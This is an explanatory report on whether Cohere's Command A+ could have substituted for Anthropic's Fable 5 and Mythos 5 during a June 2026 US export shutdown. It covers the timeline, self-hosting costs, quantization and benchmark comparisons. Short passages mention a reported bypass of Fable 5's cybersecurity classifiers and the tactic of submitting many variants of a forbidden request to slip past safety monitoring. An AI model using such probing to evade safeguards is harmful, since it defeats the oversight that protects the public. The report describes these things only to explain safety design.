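# Whether Cohere's Models Could Replace Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

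## What was withdrawn, when, and who lost access

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and operate other software. The American company Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use them, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. In the meantime its users had to run something else, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, reported a surge of enquiries. Whether Cohere's models could have replaced Anthropic's depends on the task and on which of two quite different groups of customers needed it done.

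### From launch to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic fitted Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier flagged a request, Anthropic's next-strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 and let only vetted organisations use it. Most of them came from Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that had since April given organisations an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix security flaws in their own systems.

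Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. It was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two departures from past practice. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and it had advised companies for years that using software remotely over the internet did not count as an export. The order counted such use as an export for every foreign person in every country and for foreign nationals inside the United States. The ban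 covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

Anthropic suspended both models for all customers, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

As Anthropic understood it, the government was concerned that someone had found a way past the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, that it exposed no capability other public models lacked, and that it was no reason to recall a commercial product.

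On 14 June more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the administration asking it to lift the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

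Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement, for Mythos 5 only. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of recipients at over 100 companies and federal agencies. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 reopened worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own platforms, and soon after on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Glasswing partners outside the United States were still waiting for Mythos 5 at that point.

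Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new classifier to close the reported bypass. The company acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Within days, some users complained that coding had become more restricted, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

### Two groups of customers

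The larger group used Fable 5, which was open to anyone, both businesses that connected their own software to it and individual subscribers, who were to have it at no extra charge until 22 June. Anthropic described it as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but few of them can have rebuilt any of their work around it in the three days they had it. Some customers, such as the payments company Stripe, had longer because Anthropic had let them test the model before launch. For most of the rest, losing Fable 5 meant going back to whatever they had been using on 8 June. The loss was probably hardest on organisations whose systems switched automatically to the newest model, and on those that had already planned work around abilities they had only just seen.

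These customers could still use every other generally available Claude model, including Opus 4.8, as well as the models of Anthropic's competitors. Fable 5 customers lost almost nothing on requests for help with breaking into a computer network, or on most biology questions, because the classifiers had already been sending those requests to Opus 4.8. On 12 June they lost Fable 5's advantage on everything else, which Anthropic said grew with the length and complexity of the task.

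The Mythos 5 group was much smaller. Roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, had received Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, and from 9 June all of them could upgrade to Mythos 5. They wanted to search for unknown flaws in software, which Fable 5 did not allow, so Opus 4.8 was a much bigger downgrade for them than for Fable 5 users.

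Some of them, however, still had Mythos Preview. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* notes that several companies told Bloomberg they did, but only Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Dragos, which secures industrial systems, confirmed it on the record. Anthropic had told Preview users to expect Mythos 5 to be "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" what they already had, at less than half the price, so an American defender who kept the Preview had lost a discount and a modest improvement.

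Partners abroad seem to have fared worse. No organisation outside the United States has confirmed that it kept Mythos Preview, and several reportedly lost their place in the programme:

- **South Korea.** The government's Korea Internet & Security Agency, the carrier SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics had gained access early in June and then lost it, according to The Korea Times (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*. The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* adds the chipmaker SK hynix, and reports that the Korean members had joined so recently that they were not yet actively using the model.
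- **The European Union.** Anthropic had decided at the end of May to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported. After the order Anthropic withdrew the offer. Accounts conflict on whether ENISA ever had a working connection. The Next Web lists it, with NATO, among the bodies that had gained access, yet the same article has Anthropic still in talks with ENISA days before the cutoff. An invitation that lapsed is the likelier story.
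- **Australia.** Security agencies there had received access to a preview about two weeks before the ban, according to Information Age. When Fable 5 returned to Australia at the start of July, Mythos did not.

Anthropic named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in its statement and promised that its other models would be unaffected, so it is not obvious why the Preview became unavailable abroad. The wording of the order may explain it, since Mayer Brown describes a licence requirement on Anthropic's "Mythos and Fable models", which could be read to include the Preview. Anthropic declined to explain how it was deciding. Glasswing's foreign members had the greatest need of a substitute from outside the United States. They were among the roughly 200 organisations in the programme, and at least the Korean members had barely begun.

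### Cohere

Cohere is a Toronto company that develops language models and sells them mainly to businesses and governments. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that its cofounder and chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had spent years planning for the possibility that a foreign government might abruptly cut off access to leading models. Cohere pitches control, since customers can install its models on their own premises. Its strongest general model that June was Command A+, released in May. BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* reports that on 15 June its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said on television that Cohere had received a "huge number of inbounds" from businesses wanting to diversify their suppliers, and many more from governments outside the United States and China. These enquiries, reported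 by the seller three days after the shutdown, are decent evidence of worry, but they reveal little about whether anyone had moved work to Cohere's models or how well the models had then done it.

### Some terms

Language models read and write text in **tokens**, which are often parts of words, and developers usually charge by the token. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. A request that gave the model 100,000 tokens of documents and got back a 2,000-token summary cost $1.10, of which $1.00 was for reading. The **context window** is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. If a customer's documents exceed it, someone has to split them up or pick out the relevant passages first. A model that works for hours can also exceed it, and then has to rely on notes it made earlier.

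Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called its parameters or weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Anthropic does not publish its weights. Every request to Fable 5 went to servers that Anthropic or one of its cloud partners operated, so Anthropic could end all use of it in an evening. An **open-weight** model, such as Command A+, is one whose weights anybody can download and run within the terms of its licence. **Self-hosting** means running a model on machines the customer controls, without calling the developer's servers. A self-hosted copy keeps working if the developer withdraws the model or a government bars new exports of it, although the customer has to find the hardware and people to run it.

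An **agentic task** is one in which the model takes many steps with tools, such as editing files, running a program, or querying a database, and each step depends on the ones before. Anthropic's launch announcement, for example, describes Fable 5 playing the video game Pokémon FireRed from start to finish using only screenshots. Small differences in reliability add up over such a task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% a step, it will finish about 90% of the time. Two models that seem equally good at answering single questions can therefore differ widely on agentic tasks.

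A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. FrontierCode, from the software company Cognition, tests whether models can solve difficult programming problems with code that meets professional standards. A benchmark is more useful to customers the more closely it resembles their own work, and that resemblance varies a lot.

### What counts as a substitute

A model was a substitute for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 if it could do the particular job well enough, within the customer's limits on data, cost and switching time. A non-US substitute also had to come from a developer based outside the United States.

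Whether a model works "well enough" depends on the job. The same model could be good enough for an insurer that wanted summaries of claims letters but not for a software company that wanted a large program rewritten overnight. The insurer may never have needed Fable 5, in which case a much weaker model would have served it just as well.

The limit on data could rule out either Anthropic's models or a replacement. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some organisations with confidential records could not accept this, so a self-hosted model had an advantage for them before they compared the quality of the answers. Cost includes the price per token and, for a self-hosted model, the machines and staff.

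Time is the hardest limit to judge fairly, because nobody knew on 12 June that the shutdown would last nineteen days. Anthropic was calling the order a misunderstanding and promising to restore access as soon as possible, so waiting was a reasonable choice. Switching also required several checks. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised affected companies to first find every internal tool that might still be calling the suspended models. Before sending the work elsewhere, they were to check whether their client commitments, data-handling rules, validation procedures or industry regulations called for further review. A small company with one chatbot might have finished in an afternoon, but a bank that needed a month to approve a new model would have finished after Fable 5 was back. The bank would have had a reason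 to continue only if it expected to need the replacement again.

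## The case for Cohere: control and enough capability

Cohere's executives thought customers should expect to need a replacement again. They argued that a company should not build on a model that somebody else can withdraw, and that most companies do not need the most capable models for their work. A customer had a reason to switch to Cohere only if both claims were true. A model that nobody else can withdraw is of little use if it cannot do the work, and a company satisfied with a weaker model could have gone back to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, unless it feared losing that too.

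### Renting and owning

Five days after the order, as the leaders of the G7 democracies met, Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, argued that anyone who rents AI gives up control over their data, their security and whether they have access at all. He proposed three tests of whether a buyer is really independent:

1. The buyer can adapt the model to its own needs and decides when to update it.
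2. The data stay on infrastructure inside the country, and no outside company can reach into the hardware or software.
3. The buyer can move the same system between clouds or onto its own premises, and can keep it running if an outside supplier shuts down its services.

Fable 5's users could not keep their systems running on 12 June, and they did not decide when the model changed. When it returned with a stricter classifier, customers who preferred the earlier version could not go on using it.

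Gomez told Nolan that computer scientists learn early not to build a system with a single point of failure, meaning one component whose loss stops everything. To avoid this, Cohere gives customers both the model and the software that runs it. Customers can install both in their own data centres, even on machines with no internet connection, and Cohere then cannot access the system remotely or revoke the service.

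Nick Frosst, another of Cohere's cofounders, applied the argument to countries. He said on a podcast that if all of a company's technology comes from one country that cuts off access every now and again, "that's not a foundation you can build on". According to BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?*, he recorded the interview before the ban, so he was describing a risk he already saw, although he was also selling a product that addressed it. BetaKit reported that Pineau, who spoke after the ban, thought customers wanted control over a predictable set of technology, which the recall had made less predictable.

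Some buyers had come to a similar view before June. In BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026), the president of Bell AI, part of the Canadian telecoms company Bell, says Bell wanted nobody in another jurisdiction to be able to decide what runs and what doesn't. Bell is Cohere's partner as well as its customer, so its view is not neutral. Gomez has said that the United States supplied roughly 80% of Cohere's revenue in 2025 and less than half by early 2026, while the business more than doubled. On those figures, sales elsewhere grew at least fivefold before the order.

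The argument is stronger because the order reversed years of Commerce Department advice. A careful customer who checked the rules in May would have found little to worry about. Customers cannot manage the risk by checking the rules if a government can change its interpretation of them in an evening.

But a company could follow Gomez's rule about single points of failure without moving fully to Cohere. It could keep a second model installed and tested while continuing to use Fable 5 every day. It would lose no capability in normal times, but it would have to pay for the second model and maintain it.

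### Fitting the model onto two chips

A customer who wants to own a model in Gomez's sense needs machines that can run it. Large models run on GPUs, specialised chips whose memory has to hold all of the model's parameters. GPUs are expensive, and Cohere designed Command A+ to need few of them.

Command A+ is a **mixture of experts** model. A conventional "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. Command A+ has 128 blocks of parameters called experts, and for each token, a small component called a router scores them and passes the token to the eight highest-scoring ones. One further expert processes every token. Cohere Labs, the company's research arm, reports 218 billion parameters in total, with 25 billion active for each token. (The press release from Cohere (2026) gives 24 billion.) Each token therefore takes roughly 11% of the computation that a dense model of the same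 size would need. Cohere's previous reasoning model was dense and used all 111 billion of its parameters for every token.

This design saves computation but not memory. The router may pick any expert for the next token, so all 218 billion parameters have to be loaded and ready. To save memory, Cohere used **quantization**, which means storing each parameter as a less precise number. Developers usually store a parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. At 4 bits it takes half a byte, and the simple arithmetic is:

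- at 16 bits, 218 billion × 2 bytes = 436 GB
- at 4 bits, 218 billion × 0.5 bytes = 109 GB

Nvidia's H100, a common GPU in company data centres, has 80 GB of memory. Two have 160 GB, which would leave 51 GB to spare.

The 109 GB figure is too low because Cohere Labs compressed only the experts and kept the attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it, at full precision. Based on the published parameter counts, 193 billion parameters are inactive for any one token, and they belong to the 120 of 128 experts that the token doesn't use. That makes about 1.6 billion parameters per expert and about 206 billion for all 128, which leaves about 12 billion for everything else. The experts take 103 GB at 4 bits and the rest takes 24 GB at 16 bits, for an estimated total of 127 GB.

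Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so the format also stores scale factors, extra numbers that stretch those values to suit each small group of parameters. NVIDIA, which developed the format, says it reduces memory use by a factor of about 3.5 compared with 16 bits, rather than the factor of 4 that the bit counts alone would give. With the scale factors included, Command A+ needs about 140 GB, which still fits on two H100s with about 20 GB to spare.

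Cohere Labs lists these as the minimum numbers of chips for each version, where the B200 is Nvidia's newer and larger GPU:

| Version | Approximate memory for the weights | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 436 GB | 8 | 4 |
| 8-bit | 218 GB | 4 | 2 |
| 4-bit experts | 140 GB | 2 | 1 |

The spare 20 GB has to hold the intermediate results that the model stores for each token to avoid computing them again. Cohere keeps these results at full precision too. Three out of every four attention layers use only a limited window of recent tokens, so the memory they need stops growing once the window is full. This helps with long documents, which can run to 128,000 tokens. But each simultaneous user needs separate memory, so two H100s would probably suit a pilot project or a small team better than a company with hundreds of people using the model at once.

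Compression can also make a model worse. Cohere Labs explains that the damage is usually greatest in models that reason at length before answering, because small errors in each token build up. To limit the damage, Cohere trained the compressed model to reproduce the outputs of the full-precision one. It reports negligible differences in quality between the three versions. That is plausible because Cohere did not compress the most sensitive parts, but it is the developer's own measurement. A customer could easily check it by running the compressed and full-precision versions on its own documents.

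The 4-bit version reached 375 tokens a second in Cohere's tests with few simultaneous users, according to VentureBeat. Cohere ran its speed tests on a machine with eight B200s, according to a footnote in its *Introducing Command A+* (2026). A customer with two H100s should expect much lower speeds, partly because H100s cannot calculate directly in the 4-bit format.

The licence matters as much as the hardware, because without the right licence a company might have a working copy on its own machines and no right to run it. Cohere had released earlier models such as Command R+ for non-commercial use only, and a business that wanted to use the weights had to buy a separate licence. Command A+ was its first model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model commercially without paying. The copyright permission is also perpetual and irrevocable,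 so a customer with a copy could lawfully keep using it if Cohere changed its terms, stopped supporting the model or went out of business.

A model goes out of date even if the customer owns a copy. Command A+'s training data ended on 1 April 2025, so its knowledge was already more than a year old in June 2026. Under Gomez's first test, the customer decides when to update, but someone still has to produce a better model.

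### Buying and installing it

The quickest way to try Command A+ was through Cohere's API, which lets a customer's software call the model on Cohere's servers. Cohere said that use was free up to certain rate limits and that customers should use a paid service, Model Vault, for production work. In early June it still described the model as priced per token but had not published a price. A displaced customer could therefore start testing within minutes, but could not compare the cost with Fable 5's or plan to send heavy traffic through the API.

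In Model Vault, Cohere runs GPUs reserved for a single customer. In August 2026, Cohere's *Standard Vault Pricing* listed Command A+ at $57.50 an hour per instance, or $41,400 for a 30-day month of continuous use. Customers typically had to join a waitlist. An hour on one instance cost about as much as 52 Fable 5 summaries, at $1.10 for each summary of 100,000 tokens of documents. The vault could have saved money for an insurer that processed claims files all day, but it would have been far more expensive than Fable 5 for a law firm that asked a few questions an hour.

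Self-hosting has no licence fee, so the cost is in machines and staff. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) uses a price of $2.50 an hour for an H100 on the spot market, where cloud companies sell spare capacity that they can take back at short notice. At that price, two would cost roughly $3,600 for a 30-day month. A dependable service would cost more, because it needs reserved chips, a second set in case the first fails, and engineers to look after them. Self-hosting would still often be cheaper than the vault for a company that already employed those engineers.

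Cohere's strongest promise, that it cannot switch the model off, applies only to copies that customers run themselves. BetaKit's profile of Cohere places Model Vault inside the customer's environment, but Cohere's *Model Vault* describes it as a "fully managed SaaS inference platform", meaning that Cohere operates it. Cohere offers the service in the United States, the European Union and Canada. Vault customers depend on Cohere to keep the service running, which is the kind of dependence Gomez warned about. But they have a better way out than Fable 5's users had, because they can download the same weights and run them on their own machines.

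A company with idle GPUs and an engineer who had installed such a model before could probably have had Command A+ answering questions the same day. Cohere Labs' instructions amount to installing three software packages and running one command, and the 140 GB download takes about twenty minutes over a one-gigabit connection.

Deploying it across an organisation takes much longer. Bell signed its partnership with Cohere in July 2025, and nine weeks later it was rolling out North, Cohere's workplace software, to its management team. BetaKit reported that Cohere engineers were working alongside Bell's and that more than 100 uses had already been identified, so the project was well supported and the customer was willing. Bell's project was a much bigger job than replacing one model with another, but nine weeks from 12 June would have been 14 August, more than six weeks after Fable 5 returned.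 Cohere's offer made most sense as preparation for another shutdown. In the June shutdown, it suited mainly customers who already had the hardware or already used Cohere, and whose task was simple enough to move in days.

### Anthropic's 30-day retention rule

Some organisations had a reason to look beyond Fable 5 even before the order. Banks, hospitals and law firms often hold information they are not allowed to leave with a supplier, and some had negotiated "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic did not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied on every platform, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) pointed out that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and customers could not opt out.

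Anthropic's reason was that some attacks show up only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who submits hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each may look harmless or fail by itself, and a system that discards every exchange immediately cannot detect the pattern. Anthropic promised that its staff could read retained conversations only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged them, and that it would log all such access. It also promised to delete the data after 30 days, except for data that was part of a safety investigation or that the law required it to keep.

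These precautions are reasonable, but they do not help a company whose contracts forbid any retention. Even Microsoft, which sold access to Fable 5 through its own cloud, limited its employees' use of the model while its lawyers reviewed the rule, Reuters reported on 10 June, citing The Verge. Microsoft was concerned about customer data and confidential information.

Cohere had a clear advantage on data retention. A self-hosted copy of Command A+ sends nothing to Cohere, so the customer has no retention policy to negotiate. Model Vault retains no data by default. Forrester raised a related point about Fable 5's classifiers, which customers depend on but do not operate. A company that runs its own model sets its own filters and is responsible if they fail.

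But a company that could not accept data retention had probably never put confidential work on Fable 5, and so lost little on 12 June. Anthropic let customers with zero-retention agreements keep using older Claude models on their existing terms, so such a company was choosing between Command A+ and Opus 4.8. Cohere could let it keep its data on its own premises, while Anthropic could only promise by contract to discard the data.

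Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published after the summer, acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using models with retention. Anthropic had worked with more than 100 of them on a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 with zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that in November the 30-day rule was still the default and that the exception covered customers' own internal applications. Retention was therefore a real obstacle in June, but Cohere's advantage on this point shrank within months.

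### How much company work needs a top model

Frosst summed up Cohere's view of capability as "not AGI but ROI", meaning return on investment rather than artificial general intelligence. He said customers ask Cohere's models to file expenses and summarise contracts, not to do abstract mathematics. Cohere trains its models for this work with simulated companies that have fake emails and fake internal software. An outside analysis, Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, similarly judged the drug-design example in Anthropic's announcement "likely more power than you'll need for most workflows".

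Usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to many different models, offers some support. The investor Tunguz calculated that 84% of the tokens there went to models below the state of the art. The six models behind most of that traffic delivered about 77% of the best models' measured performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price. Many developers evidently find cheaper models good enough, at least for the price. But the 84% is a share of tokens, and a company may use millions of tokens to sort emails and only a few thousand for the analysis it cares about most.

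In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested over twenty models small enough to run on local machines on more than a million questions. For everyday chat questions, a local model succeeded if a judging model rated its answer at least as good as that of a much larger open-weight model. For the other questions, the researchers checked answers against known solutions. The best single local model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 71.3% of questions. Always choosing the best local model for each question would raise the figure to 88.7%.

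Neither number measures the share of company work that a smaller model can handle. Roughly half of the questions came from the public's conversations with ChatGPT and half from a set of reasoning problems, so the average depends on that mix. The best local model scored 88.9% on the chat questions and 64.9% on the reasoning problems. Even with the best local model chosen for each question, success fell to about 60% in technical fields such as architecture and engineering. The main tests also involved a single answer each time, whereas Fable 5's advantage was supposed to grow with task length.

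Karmakar and Chatterjee tested tasks with several steps. They compared sixteen open-weight models with OpenAI's GPT-5 on thirty small exercises, in which a model had to look up records, check constraints and submit a decision. Their strongest open-weight model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, matched GPT-5 overall, but the results changed as the tasks became harder:

| Kind of task | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
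| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80% |
| One use of a tool | 100% | 98% |
| Two tools in sequence | 73% | 82% |
| Choosing a next step from a result | 53% | 51% |
| Combining sources that conflict | 40% | 42% |
| Long plans with lasting constraints | 0% | 10% |
| All tasks | 60% | 60% |

GPT-5's poor result on the easiest tasks came entirely from one exercise, where the automatic marking did not recognise its paraphrase of a passage, so Gemma's lead there means little. In the middle rows, the samples were too small to tell the models apart. GPT-5's clearest advantage was on long plans, but it still failed nine times out of ten. A model that matches a stronger one may still be inadequate, since few companies would hand over a task to a system that gets it wrong half the time. GPT-5 also dated from August 2025, and by June 2026 the best models were well ahead of it.

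Smaller models look best on narrow, carefully defined jobs. In *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically to run a public-transport information kiosk scored 91.3 on the core tasks, against 90.6 and 90.0 for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The larger models did better overall and when users tried to trip them up, and the researchers explicitly decline to conclude that small models can generally replace large ones. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) examined five places where a working home-automation system uses a language model. Local models did as well as hosted ones in four. The exception was writing code. On one type of program, Gemma 4 26B and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored 33, while the larger Claude Sonnet 5 scored 100.

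The closest evidence on office work is less encouraging. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) covers 729 tasks on three business software platforms. The two smaller open-weight models in the paper, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, scored below the leading proprietary models. The tasks require a model to operate business software, which is harder than summarising a contract and closer to what Cohere sells North to do.

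*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a new AI processor, summarises a more optimistic estimate by Belcak and colleagues (2025) that small models could handle 40–70% of the calls made to large models in three open-source agent systems. A company could cut its bill by sending the seven easy calls in a ten-call job to a small model, but it would still need a stronger model for the other three.

These studies support Frosst's view for short, well-defined tasks such as summarising, sorting and looking things up, but less so as tasks get longer or involve code. None of them tested Command A+. It has 218 billion parameters, far more than most of the models that did well, but size is a poor guide here because the bigger local models in the home-automation study were not consistently better than the smaller ones.

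Averages are also hard to apply to the displaced customers. A company that paid Fable 5's prices presumably did so for work that cheaper models had handled badly, and used other models for most routine work, such as expense claims. Even if only 10% of all company work needed a top model, the share of Fable 5's work that did could be several times that. Customers that had used Fable 5 for easy tasks out of convenience could switch to Opus 4.8, which was still available, with almost no changes. They could also have moved to Cohere without much loss of quality, but their only strong reason to do so was the fear that Washington would act against Opus 4.8 next.

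## The case that Cohere was too far behind

Command A+ was a much weaker model than Fable 5. Two independent testing firms had run both models, and their results imply that Cohere could not replace Fable 5 for any job that needed it, though neither firm argued this. On tests of general ability, Command A+ scored about the same as the small, cheap models that the leading American developers sell for routine work. Opus 4.8 was far closer to Fable 5, so a customer disappointed by the step down to Opus 4.8 would probably have been unhappier with Command A+.

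### What Fable 5's customers were paying for

Both models read text and images and write text, but Fable 5 could handle far more at once.

| | Fable 5 | Command A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can read at once | 1,000,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Longest response | 128,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
| Price per million tokens read | $10 | none published |
| Price per million tokens written | $50 | none published |

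Fable 5 could read about 1,500 pages at once and Command A+ about 190, based on the rate of 288 A4 pages to 192,000 tokens in Artificial Analysis' *Command A+*. A 600-page contract file is roughly 400,000 tokens. A customer could give Fable 5 the whole file for $4. Command A+ would have had to work from parts of it, and could miss a definition on page 20 that changed the meaning of a clause on page 500.

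Repeated questions about the same file cost less. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic charged $12.50 per million tokens to cache text and $1 per million to reread it. Caching the contract file would have cost $5 and rereading it for each further question 40 cents, so ten questions would have cost about $8.60 in reading instead of $40. The longest possible response would have added $6.40.

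Command A+ had an advantage in speed. *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's article on the launch, lists a wait of 108 seconds before Fable 5's first token. In a pre-release test on Cohere's servers, Command A+ generated 281 tokens a second. At that rate, it would have finished a 2,000-token summary about seven seconds after it started writing.

Opus 4.8 had the same million-token context window as Fable 5, at half the price per token. Customers who needed to load very long documents therefore kept that ability on 12 June and would have lost it by moving to Cohere.

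They did lose Fable 5's advantage on long and complex tasks. Anthropic says this advantage grows with the length of the task, but it is comparing Fable 5 with its own other models. Some of its evidence comes from an unusual test in which the models played the card game Slay the Spire. Giving them files for their own notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that allows a model up to 250 turns per task, provides some independent support. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 an Elo rating of 1818 and Opus 4.8 a rating of 1638. On the usual Elo scale, a 180-point lead means that judges should prefer Fable 5's work with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−180/400)), or about 74%. This is a substantial advantage over Opus 4.8, which was itself well ahead of Command A+.

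### The 28-point gap on the Intelligence Index

The broadest comparison of the two companies' models is the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of a model's results on a range of tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 4.0 of the index, used from January until mid-June 2026, gave equal weight to agentic work, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability.

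On 9 June Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on this version. Fable 5 ranked first overall and had the highest result on five of the ten tests. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) had reported a score of 37 for Command A+, level with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model available since the previous autumn. Cohere had no stronger model, and its other recent release scored 27.6, according to Artificial Analysis' *Cohere just released North Mini Code* (2026).

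Fable 5 scored about 28 points higher than Command A+ and about four points higher than Opus 4.8, so a customer who went back to Opus 4.8 lost far fewer points than one who moved to Cohere.

Cohere described the same score of 37 as "outperforming other leading open models". It was higher than the scores of some, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, but several Chinese open-weight models scored above 40 in June on a harder version of the index.

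Artificial Analysis introduced that harder version, 4.1, on 16 June, four days after Anthropic switched Fable 5 off. The firm replaced three tests with harder ones and dropped another because the best models all scored too high on it for a useful comparison. It also raised the weight of agentic work from 25% to 34%. Fable 5, marked as currently unavailable, fell to 60, and Opus 4.8 scored 56.

The announcement gives no score for Command A+. The model's published results cover five components of the new version, which carry 38% of the weight and contribute about 13 points. To score 37 again, Command A+ would have needed to average about 39% on everything else, mostly the agentic tests that had just become harder. Cohere had reported 85% on one of the tests that these replaced and 25% on another. Command A+'s score probably fell along with Fable 5's, but the version 4.0 scores are the only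 direct comparison from June.

Command A+'s published scores are now much lower than they were in June. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Command A+*, a Portuguese page from the autumn, lists it at 13, and Artificial Analysis' *Cohere* lists it at 6 on version 5.0.1, from November. The scores fell because Artificial Analysis kept replacing tests as the best models improved, and Command A+, a model from May, did worse on each new set. Comparing its 6 with Fable 5's 64.9 would make the gap look about twice as large as it was on the June tests.

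Fable 5's score also fell on the later versions, to 50 on Artificial Analysis's version 4.3, released in September. Command A+'s score of 13 seems to be from the same version, because the page lists the same tests. If so, the gap widened from 28 points to 37 without either model changing. This is some evidence that the June index understated how far behind Command A+ was on difficult work, although the newer tests also covered different kinds of work.

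The other testing firm, Vals AI, runs its own index of economically useful tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 75.15% on the day of release, and Vals AI's *Command A+* reports 24.61%. The size of this gap is uncertain because Vals AI also revises its index and does not state which version produced Command A+'s score. Both firms scored Fable 5 well above Command A+.

### Knowing the answer and admitting ignorance

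Humanity's Last Exam, one of the index's general tests, is a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields. Fable 5 answered 53% correctly and Command A+ about 11%. Few companies need answers to questions like these, but one that did could not have used Command A+ for them.

AA-Omniscience tests how many facts a model knows and whether it guesses when it doesn't know. A model gains a point for each right answer, loses a point for each wrong one and gets nothing for declining to answer. The score is the total per 100 questions, so it ranges from −100 to 100. Fable 5 scored 40 at its launch, the highest score up to that point, and Command A+ scored −4.

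Command A+'s score comes from two published rates. It answered 9% of the questions correctly. Its "non-hallucination rate" was 86%, which means that among the questions it failed to answer correctly, it declined 86% and gave a wrong answer to the other 14%. Out of 100 questions:

- it got 9 right, which left 91
- it answered 14% of those 91 wrongly, or 12.7
- it declined the remaining 78.3
- its score was 9 − 12.7 = −3.7, or about −4

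Artificial Analysis (2026) published the same two rates for Fable 5 in September, after changing the model that grades the answers. Fable 5 answered 65.4% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 63.6% of the rest. These rates give a score of about 43, slightly above the 40 it received in June.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
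| Command A+ (May) | 9 | 12.7 | 78.3 | 41% |
| Fable 5 (September) | 65.4 | 22.0 | 12.6 | 75% |

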